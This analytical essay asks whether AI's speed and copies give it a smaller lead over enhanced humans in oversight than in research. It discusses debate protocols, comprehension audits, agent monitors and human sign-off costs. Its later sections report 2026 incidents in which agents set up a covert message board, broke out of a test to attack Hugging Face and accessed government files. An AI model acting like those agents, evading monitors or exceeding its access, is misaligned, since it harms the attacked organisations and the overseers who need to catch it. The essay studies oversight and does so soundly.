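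Judgment can be slow for two reasons. One is that a decision may depend on earlier ones, as when a researcher cannot choose her third experiment until she has seen the result of the second. Speed helps in that case, but copies don't. The other is that one person may have to hold the whole case in mind. A trial with 24 days of evidence would last two days if each of the twelve jurors heard a different twelfth of it, but no juror could then compare the alibi with the phone records that contradict it. The jurors could hear the evidence in almost any order, so the trial is long only because each of them has to take in all of it. An AI system that reads quickly could do that in minutes, or people might avoid the need for it by splitting the case more cleverly.

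### The novelty bottleneck

Judgment plays the part of Amdahl's sequential work in a model by Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*. A task consists of E small decisions. For most of them, an AI agent can guess what the person in charge wants. For a share ν, the novelty of the task, it cannot guess, and the person has to decide. The person also checks the agent's output, corrects its mistakes and breaks the task into pieces. Liang assumes that all of this takes effort in proportion to E, so total human effort is

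H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

where c_v, c_c and c_d are the effort per decision spent on verifying, correcting and dividing up the work. A better agent lowers these numbers, but a task twice as long still takes the person twice the effort.

In one of Liang's settings, 30% of decisions are novel, and specifying each of those takes the person one unit of effort. Checking takes 0.05 units per decision, and fixing a mistake takes 2. If the agent gets 95% of routine decisions and 30% of novel ones right, the person spends an average of 0.84 units per decision. A much better agent gets 99% and 70% right, catches four fifths of its own mistakes and needs less checking, which cuts the average to 0.36. Of that, 0.30 is the effort of specifying novel decisions, and no improvement in the agent's accuracy removes it.

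Liang simulated several such settings, and in all of them human effort grew in proportion to the size of the task. The assumptions guarantee this, because the program adds up the same average effort for every decision. The simulations therefore illustrate the model but do not test it, and Liang writes that they do not "prove" it. Liang also cites METR's 2025 trial, in which 16 experienced developers took 19% longer to complete tasks on their own software when they used AI tools. Liang attributes the slowdown to high novelty, but nobody measured novelty in that trial. Without an independent measure, the model could explain any slowdown by high novelty and any speedup by low novelty, so no data could count against it.

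Some of the assumptions also look fragile. One instruction can settle many decisions, as when an editor tells a writer to follow the house style. And an agent might learn what the person wants. If the chance that the person must decide fell as 1/t, where t is the number of decisions so far, a task with 5,000 decisions would need about nine instructions, compared with 1,500 if the chance stayed at 30%. Liang thinks this kind of learning is the most likely way for the model to fail, and wrote in March 2026 that no current system did it.

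On the other hand, people often discover what they want only when they see a result. Suppose somebody gives an agent $10,000 and asks for an app that earns $100,000 a year. The goal seems complete until the agent proposes something of doubtful legality, or a product for a market the owner cannot support. The owner could hardly have listed these objections beforehand, so these decisions do come one after another.

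Liang also claims that major insights form a chain, because each depends on understanding the one before, so faster thinkers can produce them sooner but extra agents cannot. If a person has to supply the insight, a fast AI still has to wait for it. Liang argues that if 10% of science is serial insight, Amdahl's law limits the speedup to tenfold, which fits Amodei's guess of a century of biology in 5 to 10 years. The 10% is an assumption, and Amodei thinks that most major discoveries in biology do not depend on one another.

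Several people can share the decisions, but they then have to keep them consistent. In Liang's example with 5,000 decisions, the best team without AI has 100 members. If agents multiply each member's output by ten and cut the work per decision to a tenth, the best team has 18 members and works only 1.8 times as fast, because each member has much more output to reconcile with everyone else's. The amounts of work assumed in this example are invented too.

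### Choosing the next experiment

AI systems could speed up these decisions if they could make them well. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives some evidence on one of them, choosing what a researcher should do next. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had gone off on a detour while working with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. Claude models were shown the work up to each moment and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen better. It favored Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time.

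The rise is informative because both models were tested on the same moments. The 64% is much less informative because Anthropic had picked moments at which the researcher had made a poor choice. When it repeated the test on 127 moments at which the researcher had made a strong choice, the models won only about 20% of the time. At those win rates, a model would beat the researcher more than half the time only if over two thirds of the researcher's choices were poor. The judge was also a Claude model, which may favour suggestions like its own, and it had information about where the researcher's path had led but had to estimate where the alternative would have gone.

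Anthropic calls direction-setting a "single-digit fraction" of the work and argues that people could each steer far more research if they spent most of their time on it while Claude did the rest. By Amdahl's formula, a fraction between 1% and 9% would limit the speedup to between 100 and 11 times, even if Claude did the rest instantly. Anthropic published no measurement to support the phrase. It suggests that poor judgment would not hold AI back much, because ideas that change the field arrive years apart and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

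However, the fraction might grow as the rest of the work speeds up. People learn what is worth trying partly by doing the work themselves, and one Anthropic employee described days when everything broke and they realized they had no idea what they had been doing. Staff were also producing far more ideas and projects than the company could pursue, so somebody had to turn down more of them than before, which required more judgments.

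### Ten minutes each

If judgment is slow mainly because one person has to hold the whole case in mind, splitting the case into pieces that make sense on their own should help. The research organisation Ought called this factored cognition. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes a thought experiment in which a person has 15 minutes to answer a hard question but can delegate up to 100 tasks to very fast copies of themselves. Each copy also has 15 minutes by its own clock and can delegate to 100 more. With three levels of delegation, about a million copies would contribute a quarter of a million hours of thought. Even at human speed, the answer could arrive in about an hour if everyone sent out all their tasks at once. It would take far longer if each task depended on the answer to the last.

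Ought wanted to divide judgment into small steps to help with AI alignment. A machine learning system can learn to imitate 15 minutes of human work more easily than ten years of it, because short examples are easy to collect in large numbers. If small steps add up to good judgment, developers could build a capable system out of steps that people understand.

*Solving math problems by relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes an experiment in which 103 volunteers took turns at mathematical programming puzzles between September and November 2018. Each worked for ten minutes, then passed the notes and code to someone who had not seen the earlier work. They spent 48 hours in total on 40 problems and solved four. The organisers estimated that a player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem, so 48 hours should have been enough to solve at least 32.

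Most of the inefficiency came from catching up on what previous players had done. One player sometimes opened a ten-page document of earlier attempts and spent the whole ten-minute turn reading it. The same player made the most progress when a predecessor had left a clear next step that didn't require understanding the full problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. In the longest chain, 41 people spent a total of nearly seven hours on one puzzle, and the code still had a mistake in one line at the end. Finding it required understanding both the problem and the program, and ten minutes was too short for that.

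Goldhaber and Evans drew few conclusions, since the players were inexperienced and there was no controlled comparison with people working alone. The players worked one after another, so the experiment measured the overhead of handing a problem over, not the gain from dividing it. That overhead should be much lower for copies of an AI system, which can read ten pages in seconds.

Ought (2020) then tested whether people could judge an argument by dividing the work. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims, and supported those with short quotations. Another expert added quotations that undermined the smaller claims. Each judge saw one step of this argument without the rest of the review, and estimated how likely the step was to hold. If the judges thought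 any step unlikely, Ought counted the whole claim as false.

The method rejected 24 of the 25 false claims but accepted only 10 of the 24 true ones, for an accuracy of 69%. Calling every claim false would have scored 51%, and people who saw only the claim did no better than chance. Ought chose the rule for combining the judges' estimates after seeing the data, and two other reasonable rules gave 59% and 55%, so the 69% probably overstates the method's accuracy.

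The mistakes are more instructive than the score. One false claim said that a film was about high-school activists. The quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", and only details scattered through the review, such as one character's college degree, showed that they were adults. Some true claims failed because the reviewer had conveyed an opinion through two paragraphs of description, and no single sentence expressed it. In both cases the evidence was spread across the text, and the judges saw only parts of it. The experiment used very small arguments, and Ought hoped that larger ones would fix some of this. But the reviews were only about a page long, so one person could have read a whole review in a few minutes.

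### Letting two AI systems argue

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, saves the judge's time in a different way. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person judges which one won. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. One AI writes the code. The other reviews it and claims a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coder defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer picks the step that calls a library and claims the library behaves differently than the coder says. The coder quotes the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company runs another version. The judge only has to check which version the company runs.

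The judge saves time by following only one branch of the argument. If every claim rests on ten smaller ones and the argument is five levels deep, there are 100,000 claims at the bottom, and the judge examines one of them. The debaters have to search the rest, but speed and copies help them do so, and machine labour replaces work the judge would otherwise have to do.

A later paper, *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), calculates how little the judge needs to read in an ideal case. In the circuit value problem from earlier, the task is to find the output of a network of logic gates. One debater, Alice, writes down the value of every gate. The other, Bob, points to a gate whose value does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer and Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs. For a network of a billion gates, this comes to about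 33 bits, 30 for the pointer and 3 for the values. Bob can find a wrong gate quickly because, once Alice has written down all the values, any number of copies can check the gates at the same time.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every question an efficient debate can settle, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's size. The result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. It also ignores the effort of understanding those bits, which is tiny when checking a logic gate but may be large when checking a claim about a drug's side effects.

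Judges may also decide badly. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), AI debaters defended opposing statements for three rounds and were told to use persuasive rhetoric as well as logic and never to concede. If the finding in the title holds generally, a company could not save more human time by using a cheap, weaker AI model as the judge. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) controlled the style in which debaters presented fixed facts, evidence and conclusions. If style can sway a judge, giving the judge only one step to review does not make the decision safer.

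### Flaws that nobody can find

Debate works only if the honest side can find the flaw. In 2020 Beth Barnes described obfuscated arguments, which can prevent this. The dishonest debater breaks an easy question into subclaims so difficult that neither side can tell which one is false, even if both know that one must be. Suppose a false conclusion rests on 1,000 technical estimates, one of them wrong, and each would take weeks to check. An opponent who challenges one at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the error. Otherwise the judge sees a sound step and sides with the dishonest debater. Extra copies of the honest debater may not help enough, because the dishonest one can make the search take far more work while doing little extra itself.

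A 2024 protocol avoids the problem by making the debaters write out the full argument, which takes them a great deal of work. In the 2025 protocol, prover-estimator debate, Alice splits her claim into subclaims and Bob estimates the probability that each is true, so he no longer has to find the flaw. Alice must then choose a subclaim and argue that Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If Alice's claim rests on 1,000 estimates, Bob can give each a 99.5% chance of being right. If their errors are independent, the chance that all 1,000 are right is then under 1%. Alice wins only if she can show that one of Bob's probabilities is wrong, which she can't do if she cannot locate the flaw either.

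An honest Alice with 1,000 correct steps has the same difficulty, because the gap between 99.5% and 100% is too small to argue about. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee her a win only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims do not change the conclusion. The protocol rejects true claims that have no stable argument. The researchers accept this limitation because they think people should distrust any conclusion that depends on exact values of many imprecise judgments. Against a dishonest Alice, an honest Bob wins on average with effort comparable to hers, whether or not her argument is stable. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by the definition of stability. Three of the co-authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version uses the corrected definition.

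Those three and Brown-Cohen then designed a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a claim that is true if most of the sound papers in a field support it. Alice says that 66 of 99 papers do. If the claim is false, at most 49 can, so she is lying about at least 17 of her 66, or about a quarter. Bob could check 16 at random and catch a lie about 99% of the time. If Alice instead says that 50 of the 99 support the claim, a single bad paper would overturn it, and Bob would have to check all 50. The protocol lets him object that her argument is too sensitive, and she loses.

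The new protocol works on every question, not just on average, and honesty is the best strategy for both debaters whatever the other does. But the number of runs needed still rises steeply with the depth of the argument. If Bob has a one-in-four chance of choosing a false subclaim at each level, his chance of reaching a false claim at the bottom of a five-level argument is at least 1 in 1,024, and he needs about 4,700 runs to be 99% sure of reaching one. Checking everything would require looking at about 9.5 billion claims. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box that answers one question at a time. People could not answer thousands of questions for every debate, so a model would probably have to predict most of their answers. Copies could then do the runs in parallel, but the outcome would depend on how accurate those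 predictions were.

The debaters must also agree at the start on how the subclaims settle the main claim. For example, before the debate can save any time, someone must judge whether a majority of sound papers is enough evidence to approve a drug.

### How much serial time alignment research needs

Nate Soares argued in *A note about differential technological development* (2022) that the hardest part of alignment research cannot be divided. He was responding to researchers who justify work that makes AI more capable by saying that it advances alignment even more. In his simplified model, alignment takes 1,000 person-years. Researchers can divide 900 of them into five-year pieces and work on these in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 form four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people join.

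Even if all four pieces run side by side, the project takes at least 25 years. If AGI is 26 years away, research that brings it two years closer leaves too little time to finish the project in this model, even if the same research completes all 900 years of divisible work. A mind that thought ten times as fast could finish a 25-year piece in two and a half years, if the piece consists entirely of thinking.

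Soares gives two reasons for expecting such long pieces of work. Some advances, such as general relativity, seem to need one person to spend years rebuilding the basic concepts. Fields also often grow up around slightly wrong ideas, which persist until a new generation learns the techniques while still young enough to see the problem differently. This second delay comes more from raising people than from thinking. AI developers can train a new model in months, but a model that learns from the same texts may inherit the same ideas. A commenter who favoured enhancing people said that this would also take time, and thought that highly enhanced adults were possible in 30 years.

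Soares did not compare this with the serial time that capabilities research needs, and another commenter pointed out that his conclusion depends on that comparison. If building AGI also requires a long series of steps that must be done in order, alignment researchers who work only on the parts that can be divided hardly bring AGI closer. The commenter supposed that Soares thinks few such steps remain, which amounts to believing that today's methods will lead to AGI without fundamentally new insights.

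Others doubted that alignment has to be so serial. One commenter noted that all of Soares's examples come from mathematics and theory, whereas engineering divides well, as the pace of wartime technology shows. A reply was that engineers could divide the work on alignment too, but only once somebody knew what a solution would involve. Another commenter thought that, instead of a complete theory, a rough craft that keeps human-level AI under control might be enough, if that AI then helped to improve the craft before more capable systems arrived. A practical objection was that favouring serial work assumes people can tell which work is serial, when they may learn this only from the results of work they can divide.

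Soares invented his figures for the argument, and nobody has measured alignment research in this way. He agreed that part of it divides well, such as studying how an AI system thinks, which an army of people could do if they had good enough tools for seeing inside it. In an April 2026 test, Anthropic set AI agents a problem that divides well. A weak model had to supervise the training of a stronger one, and the agents looked for ways to bring the strong model closer to the performance it would have had if trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents worked in parallel, shared their findings and closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing.

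If the two researchers worked 40 hours each, the agents worked ten times as many hours and closed about four times as much of the gap. The agents designed every experiment themselves, which counts against the view that AI can only carry out other people's ideas. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, so the agents could try many approaches at once and see which worked. Anthropic reported that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. A test of the research that Soares calls serial would have to leave out the scoring rule, and people would have to judge the agents' results.

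## Whether the limits shrink AI's lead more in oversight than in research

Oversight means checking what AI systems do and deciding what to allow, correct or stop. Copies can divide the reading this requires, but mostly not the judgment. If judgment makes up more of oversight than of research, the limits on speed and copies should shrink AI's lead over enhanced humans more in oversight. People could then leave most research to AI and keep enhanced humans in charge of the decisions, with a fairly small delay.

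Nobody seems to have published this comparison. Soares comes closest in *A note about differential technological development*, where he argues that alignment research is short of serial time. As a rule of thumb, he says that many people can observe how present systems behave at once, but work that needs a new theory is hard to divide. A commenter on the post thought that smarter humans could be very important for alignment, whereas building AGI might take little more than scaling up today's methods and trying variations. Both discuss research, but oversight also includes daily decisions about existing systems.

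The argument below is therefore a reconstruction from claims that different people have made separately. It needs four premises. First, thinking in which each step depends on the last, together with waiting, makes up a larger share of oversight than of research. Second, extra copies of an AI shorten neither. Third, enhanced humans can match the quality of AI's judgment, so speed and copies are AI's only advantages. Fourth, overseers can keep control without reading everything that AI systems produce.

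### The leads in numbers

This comparison covers a research project, an approval decision (such as whether to release a new model) and the screening of logs of what AI agents have done. The AI system runs 1,000 copies at 30 times human speed and is compared with one enhanced human whose work is of equal quality. Nobody has measured how an approval decision divides into kinds of work, so all the shares used here are invented.

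If 30% of an approval decision is divisible, 60% is chained and 10% is waiting, the formula from the first section gives an elapsed time of 0.30/30,000 + 0.60/30 + 0.10, or 0.12 of the time the person takes. AI's lead is then 8.3 times. The table gives the leads for all three kinds of work.

| Work | Divisible / chained / waiting | Lead from copies alone | Lead from speed alone | Lead from both |
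|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research project | 80 / 15 / 5 | 5.0 | 12 | 18 |
| Approval decision | 30 / 60 / 10 | 1.4 | 7.7 | 8.3 |
| Screening logs | 98 / 2 / 0 | 48 | 30 | about 1,430 |

Copies alone support the argument that the limits shrink AI's lead more in oversight than in research. A thousand copies at human speed finish the research project five times as fast as one person, but approve or reject a release only 1.4 times as fast. Speed weakens the argument because it shortens thinking that must happen in sequence as much as work that can be divided. An approval that would take an enhanced human ten working days would take the fast AI a little over one.

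Most of that one day is waiting, so the gap between 18 and 8.3 comes mainly from the assumption that approvals involve twice as much waiting as research. If only 2% of an approval were waiting and 68% were chained thinking, AI's lead would be 23 times, more than in research. The 2% is plausible, because much of the waiting in a real approval is for a colleague to reply or a committee to meet, and an AI system that decided alone would need neither.

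The work of screening logs can be divided almost perfectly among AI copies, and AI's lead in it is far larger than in research. If oversight were half screening and half approval, AI would do all of it about 17 times as fast as one person, close to its lead of 18 times in research. So the claim can hold for decisions, but it doesn't hold for oversight as a whole.

However, enhanced humans could leave the screening to AI and make the decisions themselves. Their disadvantage would then be the 8.3 in the table. This works only to the extent that they can rely on the screening, and copies of one model tend to miss the same flaws.

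### Teams of enhanced humans

The comparison so far is with one person, which makes AI's lead look larger than it would against a team. A team can split up the divisible work, as AI copies do, and so cut much of the time it takes. The table below gives AI's lead over teams of different sizes, using the same invented shares and leaving out the time people spend coordinating.

| Size of the human team | AI's lead in research | AI's lead in approval |
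|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 8.3 |
| 5 | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| 6 | 6.1 | 6.2 |
| 100 | 3.8 | 5.9 |

Against a team of six enhanced humans, the ranking has already reversed, and AI's lead is larger in oversight than in research. The team can divide 80% of research among its members, so the remaining 20% limits it most, and a quarter of that is waiting that AI can't shorten either. In an approval, thinking that must be done in sequence limits the team most, and there a mind 30 times as fast has a clear advantage.

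This is a more serious problem for the argument than the uncertainty about the shares, because nobody proposes to set a single enhanced human against an AI company. Copies are still worth very little in approval. Against the team of 100, a thousand copies at human speed would lead by 4% in research and by less than 1% in approval. The argument is right that copies matter less for judgment, but AI's lead over a large team comes almost entirely from speed, which helps with judgment more than with research.

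AI's thinking speed is uncertain, and thirty times human speed was already close to the limit for large models on the chips Erdil studied. If AI thought only three times as fast as people, its lead over the team of 100 would be between 2 and 2.5 times in both oversight and research.

### Research that is mostly waiting

The ranking also reverses when research involves long waits. Suppose 40% of a project is divisible, 10% is chained and 50% is waiting. The AI system then finishes only about twice as fast as a single enhanced human, and more speed or copies could not raise its lead above two. That is close to its lead in the drug development example and far below its 8.3-fold lead in approvals. If chained thinking stays at 15% of the project, AI's lead in research falls below its lead in approvals once waiting exceeds about 11.5% of the project.

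Long waits are common outside computing. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman says that legal agreements between universities and permission to use protected genetic data take many months. Hiring is slow, visas for foreign trainees can add months or years, and training a scientist to work independently takes years. Journals now need months to find willing reviewers, and revisions can take years. He thinks AI currently improves almost none of this.

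Several of these delays are themselves oversight, since committees that control access to patients' genomes and journal editors both make approval decisions. While the researcher waits, someone else is working through a chain of reasoning or a backlog. If AI made those decisions too, waiting would take up a smaller share of research and AI's lead there would grow again, so its leads in research and oversight are not independent. The people affected would have to agree to this, and patients may care who decides about their genomes as well as how soon.

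The argument is therefore strongest for work with short experiments or none, such as AI research and mathematics. Those are also the fields where fast progress worries people most.

### Whether enhanced humans can match AI's quality

The discussion so far has assumed equal quality, but the people who most want enhancement doubt that it would last. On the *If Anyone Builds It* website, Yudkowsky and Soares answer no to the question *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* They compare the idea to building a cyborg horse to compete with the Model T. This is possible in principle, but nobody could have done it in 1908, even with a twenty-year head start, because biology is harder to improve than machinery.

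Yudkowsky and Soares are just as doubtful about connecting brains to computers. Screens already deliver text about as fast as a brain can take it in. A device that did better would have to write knowledge directly into a person's beliefs and skills, and scientists are far from knowing how the brain stores them. Even if somebody learned to control ten computers by thought, an AI might control a million, ten thousand times faster. They call trying to keep up with AI "doomed", though they still favour enhancement.

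This objection is decisive if AI keeps improving, because enhanced people born today wouldn't start work for about two decades. It matters much less if governments halt AI development first, because the quality of AI systems would then be fixed. The comparison of leads therefore applies mainly if there is a halt, or while the best people and the best AI systems are roughly equal.

Humans may not need to equal AI systems to be useful in oversight, though. Even a less accurate human reviewer can catch flaws that every copy of an AI system misses. A human approver may also be worth having because a second copy of the system, though it approves work eight times sooner than a person, may share any goals that its makers did not intend. Formulas for elapsed time do not include this risk.

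### Reading less than everything

Monperrus, a software researcher, argues that people should not check AI's output at all. He thinks review works only when the checker can handle about as much work as the producer turns out, so human review of AI's work can never succeed. A competent developer writes a few hundred careful lines of code a day, and a language model writes that much in seconds. An AI can draft fifty research papers in the few hours a careful reader needs for one.

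He would be right if overseers had to read everything, but accountants and factory inspectors learn a lot from samples. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes something similar for AI companies. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and meet with the people responsible for perhaps 90 minutes. Those people would have to explain, without help from AI, how it works and why they built it that way. They wouldn't have to explain the inner workings of a neural network better than the field can. If no one could explain an important part, the company would have to pause every release that depended on it until someone could.

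A small sample can reveal a widespread problem. If a quarter of all projects would fail such an audit, 17 audits chosen at random have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. These numbers do not depend on how many projects the company runs, so the same 17 audits would work just as well if AI multiplied the number of projects by ten. This is the best support for the premise that overseers need not read everything.

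Random samples often miss rare events. If one project in a thousand contained sabotage, auditors would need to check about 4,600 random projects to have a 99% chance of catching one, and checking 17 would give them a 1.7% chance. They could improve these odds by choosing projects that look risky. Another limitation is that the audits would test whether the staff understood the work, and a team can understand a dangerous project.

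Sampling doesn't save the staff any time either. Any project might be audited, so the staff would have to understand all of them, and the number of projects grows with AI's output. But staff seem to be understanding less of the work, not more. OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, quoted in the audit proposal, wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more and that researchers increasingly depend on the models "even to perceive the world". Strictly applied, the audits would slow AI research to a pace people could follow.

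AI can also read everything and pass on only what looks suspicious. OpenAI has built a monitor that does this for the coding agents its staff use, SecurityBrief New Zealand reported. The monitor examines each session within 30 minutes of its end, sorts it by type and severity, and alerts people who can investigate. In five months it covered tens of millions of sessions, or more than 130,000 a day. If it wrongly flagged one session in a thousand and each alert took a person half an hour, about eight people could handle these alerts, while reading every session would take thousands.

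Many machines can share this kind of screening and finish it sooner, but every session still takes computing power. After incidents in 2026, OpenAI began to search about 50 petabytes of data for unauthorised activity by its agents, and expected the search to take months, according to Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations*. A thousand machines that each read a gigabyte a second could read that much data in 14 hours. But if it were all text, at about four bytes a token, it would contain some 12.5 quadrillion tokens, and having a capable language model read them would cost $12.5 billion at a dollar per million. The company would first have to narrow the search with filters that need little computing, and people would have to decide what the filters should look for.

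### How long detection took in 2026

Dates that OpenAI and others published in 2026 give some idea of how long overseers take to notice a problem. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI traced the first sign to May 12, when an agent in a training run left a note in a shared software store asking other agents for a missing file. The agents then used the store as a message board. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the board and agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. But the people who led the response to a security incident on July 5 did not know the board existed.

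Fortune (2026) dated the attack to July 9–13. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* lists what happened next. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that autonomous agents had attacked it, and OpenAI contacted it to ask about the attack. On July 19 OpenAI traced an intrusion inside its own systems and began to cancel the stolen credentials. It realised that the two incidents were the same only on July 20, a week after the attack ended, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some of the credentials and learned that they were already cancelled. Stimson (2026), in *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*, gives the same interval.

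About two weeks passed between the first note and the first time a person saw the board in use. At least five more weeks passed before the July 5 response, and its leaders still did not know of the board. Recognising the attack took another week after it ended. Other cases took longer. In June an agent got into non-public files of Australia's Medicare statistics service. TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful* gives both July and mid-August as the date OpenAI discovered this, and September 10 as the date it told the Australian government.

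Faster reading would have shortened only some of these delays. Copies could have found the note of May 12 within the hour if they had been looking for it. But in late May somebody had already seen the agents' behaviour, and it still needed someone who also knew about the other signs to judge that it mattered. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others. An AI overseer that read every team's reports might have connected the signs, which no single employee was in a position to do. That advantage would come from reading widely, and copies have it as long as one of them brings the findings together.

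Hugging Face's evidence poses the same difficulty. Fortune reports that the agent took 17,600 actions, most of which failed. At a minute per action, one person would need more than seven working weeks to read them all, and 300 people would need about an hour. But the few actions that succeeded mattered only as steps on a path, and someone who read only 59 actions might not see that path. Hugging Face said that AI agents increase both the amount of evidence defenders must interpret and the number of routes an attacker can try.

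Harm can also happen before oversight catches it. Willison reports that the agents took administrator control of several of Hugging Face's computer clusters in under 13 hours. A monitor that reports within 30 minutes of a session's end leaves little time to intervene if the session lasts all night, and an AI that thinks 30 times as fast as a person does about 15 hours of human thinking in those 30 minutes. OpenAI took a week to recognise the attack, and at that speed a single copy would do about two and a half working years of thinking in a week. Checking afterwards can limit the damage and prevent the next incident, but an action that nobody can undo has to be checked beforehand.

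### What a human sign-off costs

Checking results before anyone uses them adds to the critical path. Suppose a company requires an enhanced human to approve each research project, and approval takes 5% of the time one person would need for the whole project. If a person would need 100 days, approval takes five. At human pace this is a minor delay, 105 days instead of 100. But it nearly doubles the time for the fast AI system in the table, from 5.5 days to 10.5.

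| Who signs off | Elapsed time, as a share of the original | Days | Lead over one person working without a sign-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.055 | 5.5 | 18 |
| An AI system | 0.061 | 6.1 | 16 |
| A person twice as fast as the usual reviewer | 0.080 | 8.0 | 12.5 |
| A person | 0.105 | 10.5 | 9.5 |

With the shares for an approval decision, the AI system's sign-off takes 0.6 days instead of five. Five people working together would need 3.8 days with the same shares, a saving of 1.2 days. If enhancement helped one person find a project's weak point sooner, that person might be twice as fast without thinking any faster. That would save 2.5 days, more than adding reviewers would.

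In the formula, a human sign-off has the same effect as waiting time. It raises the share of the work that AI can't shorten from 5% to 10%, which limits AI's lead in research to tenfold, however fast the AI becomes. As the rest of the work gets faster, the reviewer takes up a larger share of the remaining time, already 48% here.

This creates pressure to drop the sign-off. A company that ran such projects one after another would finish about 66 in a year without it and about 35 with it, so a rival that skipped it would pull ahead. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines an oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. The paper describes ways automation could narrow the gap. AI could take over routine work and free researchers to check more, AI systems leave more detailed records than people do, and a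 company can watch agents continuously, which would be unacceptable with human staff. But the paper also notes that researchers might spend the time they gain on making AI more capable. A company may also forgo oversight it could afford, either because of the cost or out of negligence.

Sign-off can remain a formal requirement even when review has become nominal. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for managing AI output in fields where mistakes have serious consequences, describes how this happens. Reviewers or their employers take the blame for mistakes, their capacity grows slowly, and anyone can submit more work with almost no effort. Once the volume stays above what reviewers can handle, they approve work they have not really examined. Something like this may have happened at the company that He and colleagues studied. Inside AI companies, models may take over the reading itself. The audit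 proposal quotes an OpenAI researcher, posting as roon, who said staff had no choice but to ask one copy of Astra, the company's model, to read another's output. By his account, people had still been reading the code a generation or so earlier.

### Letting the overseer set the pace

Overseers do not have to keep up if work can't proceed without their approval. A building inspector works far more slowly than a construction crew, but people can't move into the house until the inspector approves it. On this view, AI's lead in oversight matters little, because an overseer with the authority to say no can make the work wait.

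Some software projects already work this way. *The Final Bottleneck*, a blog post on code review, describes a project called Pi that automatically closes proposed changes unless they come from people its maintainers trust. The maintainers also take breaks during which nobody may submit anything. The post contrasts this with giving in and letting a machine review the machine's code, so that people see only what has already passed. The comprehension audits would also set the pace, since a failed audit would stop the releases that depend on the work. After repeated failures, the team could not release anything until it had fixed the pattern. The same proposal mentions a plan by Lifland and colleagues to limit the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable, and to make them wait before using a new model for AI research.

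The drawback is that research then runs at the overseers' speed. In the sign-off example, a company that let reviewers set the pace would lose about half of its speed while its competitors kept theirs. A rule for every company would remove that disadvantage, but it would need enforcement, and companies in countries without the rule would still gain by skipping the sign-off.

Authority to say no also covers only the actions that someone submits for approval. The agents that set up the message board in May did not ask anyone first, and neither did the agent that entered the Medicare service. For actions like these, the overseer must either build barriers that hold without supervision or notice breaches quickly, and AI's lead is greatest in noticing them quickly. So people can keep the authority to approve or refuse, but AI probably has to do the monitoring between approvals.

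Human enhancement would also help most when overseers decide which projects go ahead. Overseers who set the pace no longer need to think fast, but they still have to be right about which projects are safe. If better judgment, without any added speed, let an enhanced human confidently approve two thirds of the sound projects instead of one third, the company could use twice as many of its results without weakening the standard.

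### Whether experiments give overseers time

Overseers might be able to do some of their checking while experiments run. In the example above, the fast AI's 5.5 days include five days of waiting, and the sign-off also takes five days. If a reviewer could do all the checking during the experiment, the sign-off would add no time and the project would still take 5.5 days. More realistically, the reviewer might spend three days on the design and code, which are available from the start, and two on the results after the experiment ends. The project would then take 7.5 days instead of 10.5.

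Running the review alongside the experiment saves time only if the experiment is harmless. If the experiment itself is dangerous, the reviewer has to approve the design first, and the three days add to the total time again. This applies to training runs and security tests of AI systems. An agent in a training run posted the first note on the message board, and the attack on Hugging Face happened during an evaluation.

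The overlap also shortens each project without reducing the reviewers' work. If a company ran 100 of these projects at once, about 18 would finish every day. Each needs five days of review, so the company would need about 91 reviewers working without a break. While an experiment runs for five days, AI copies can design further experiments, which will also need review.

The time available for oversight also varies between fields. A drug trial lasts for years, so overseers could read every document several times before the patients' results arrive, while an AI experiment may take five hours. Overseers have the most time in fields where waiting already keeps AI's lead small, and the least in AI research, where the lead is large.
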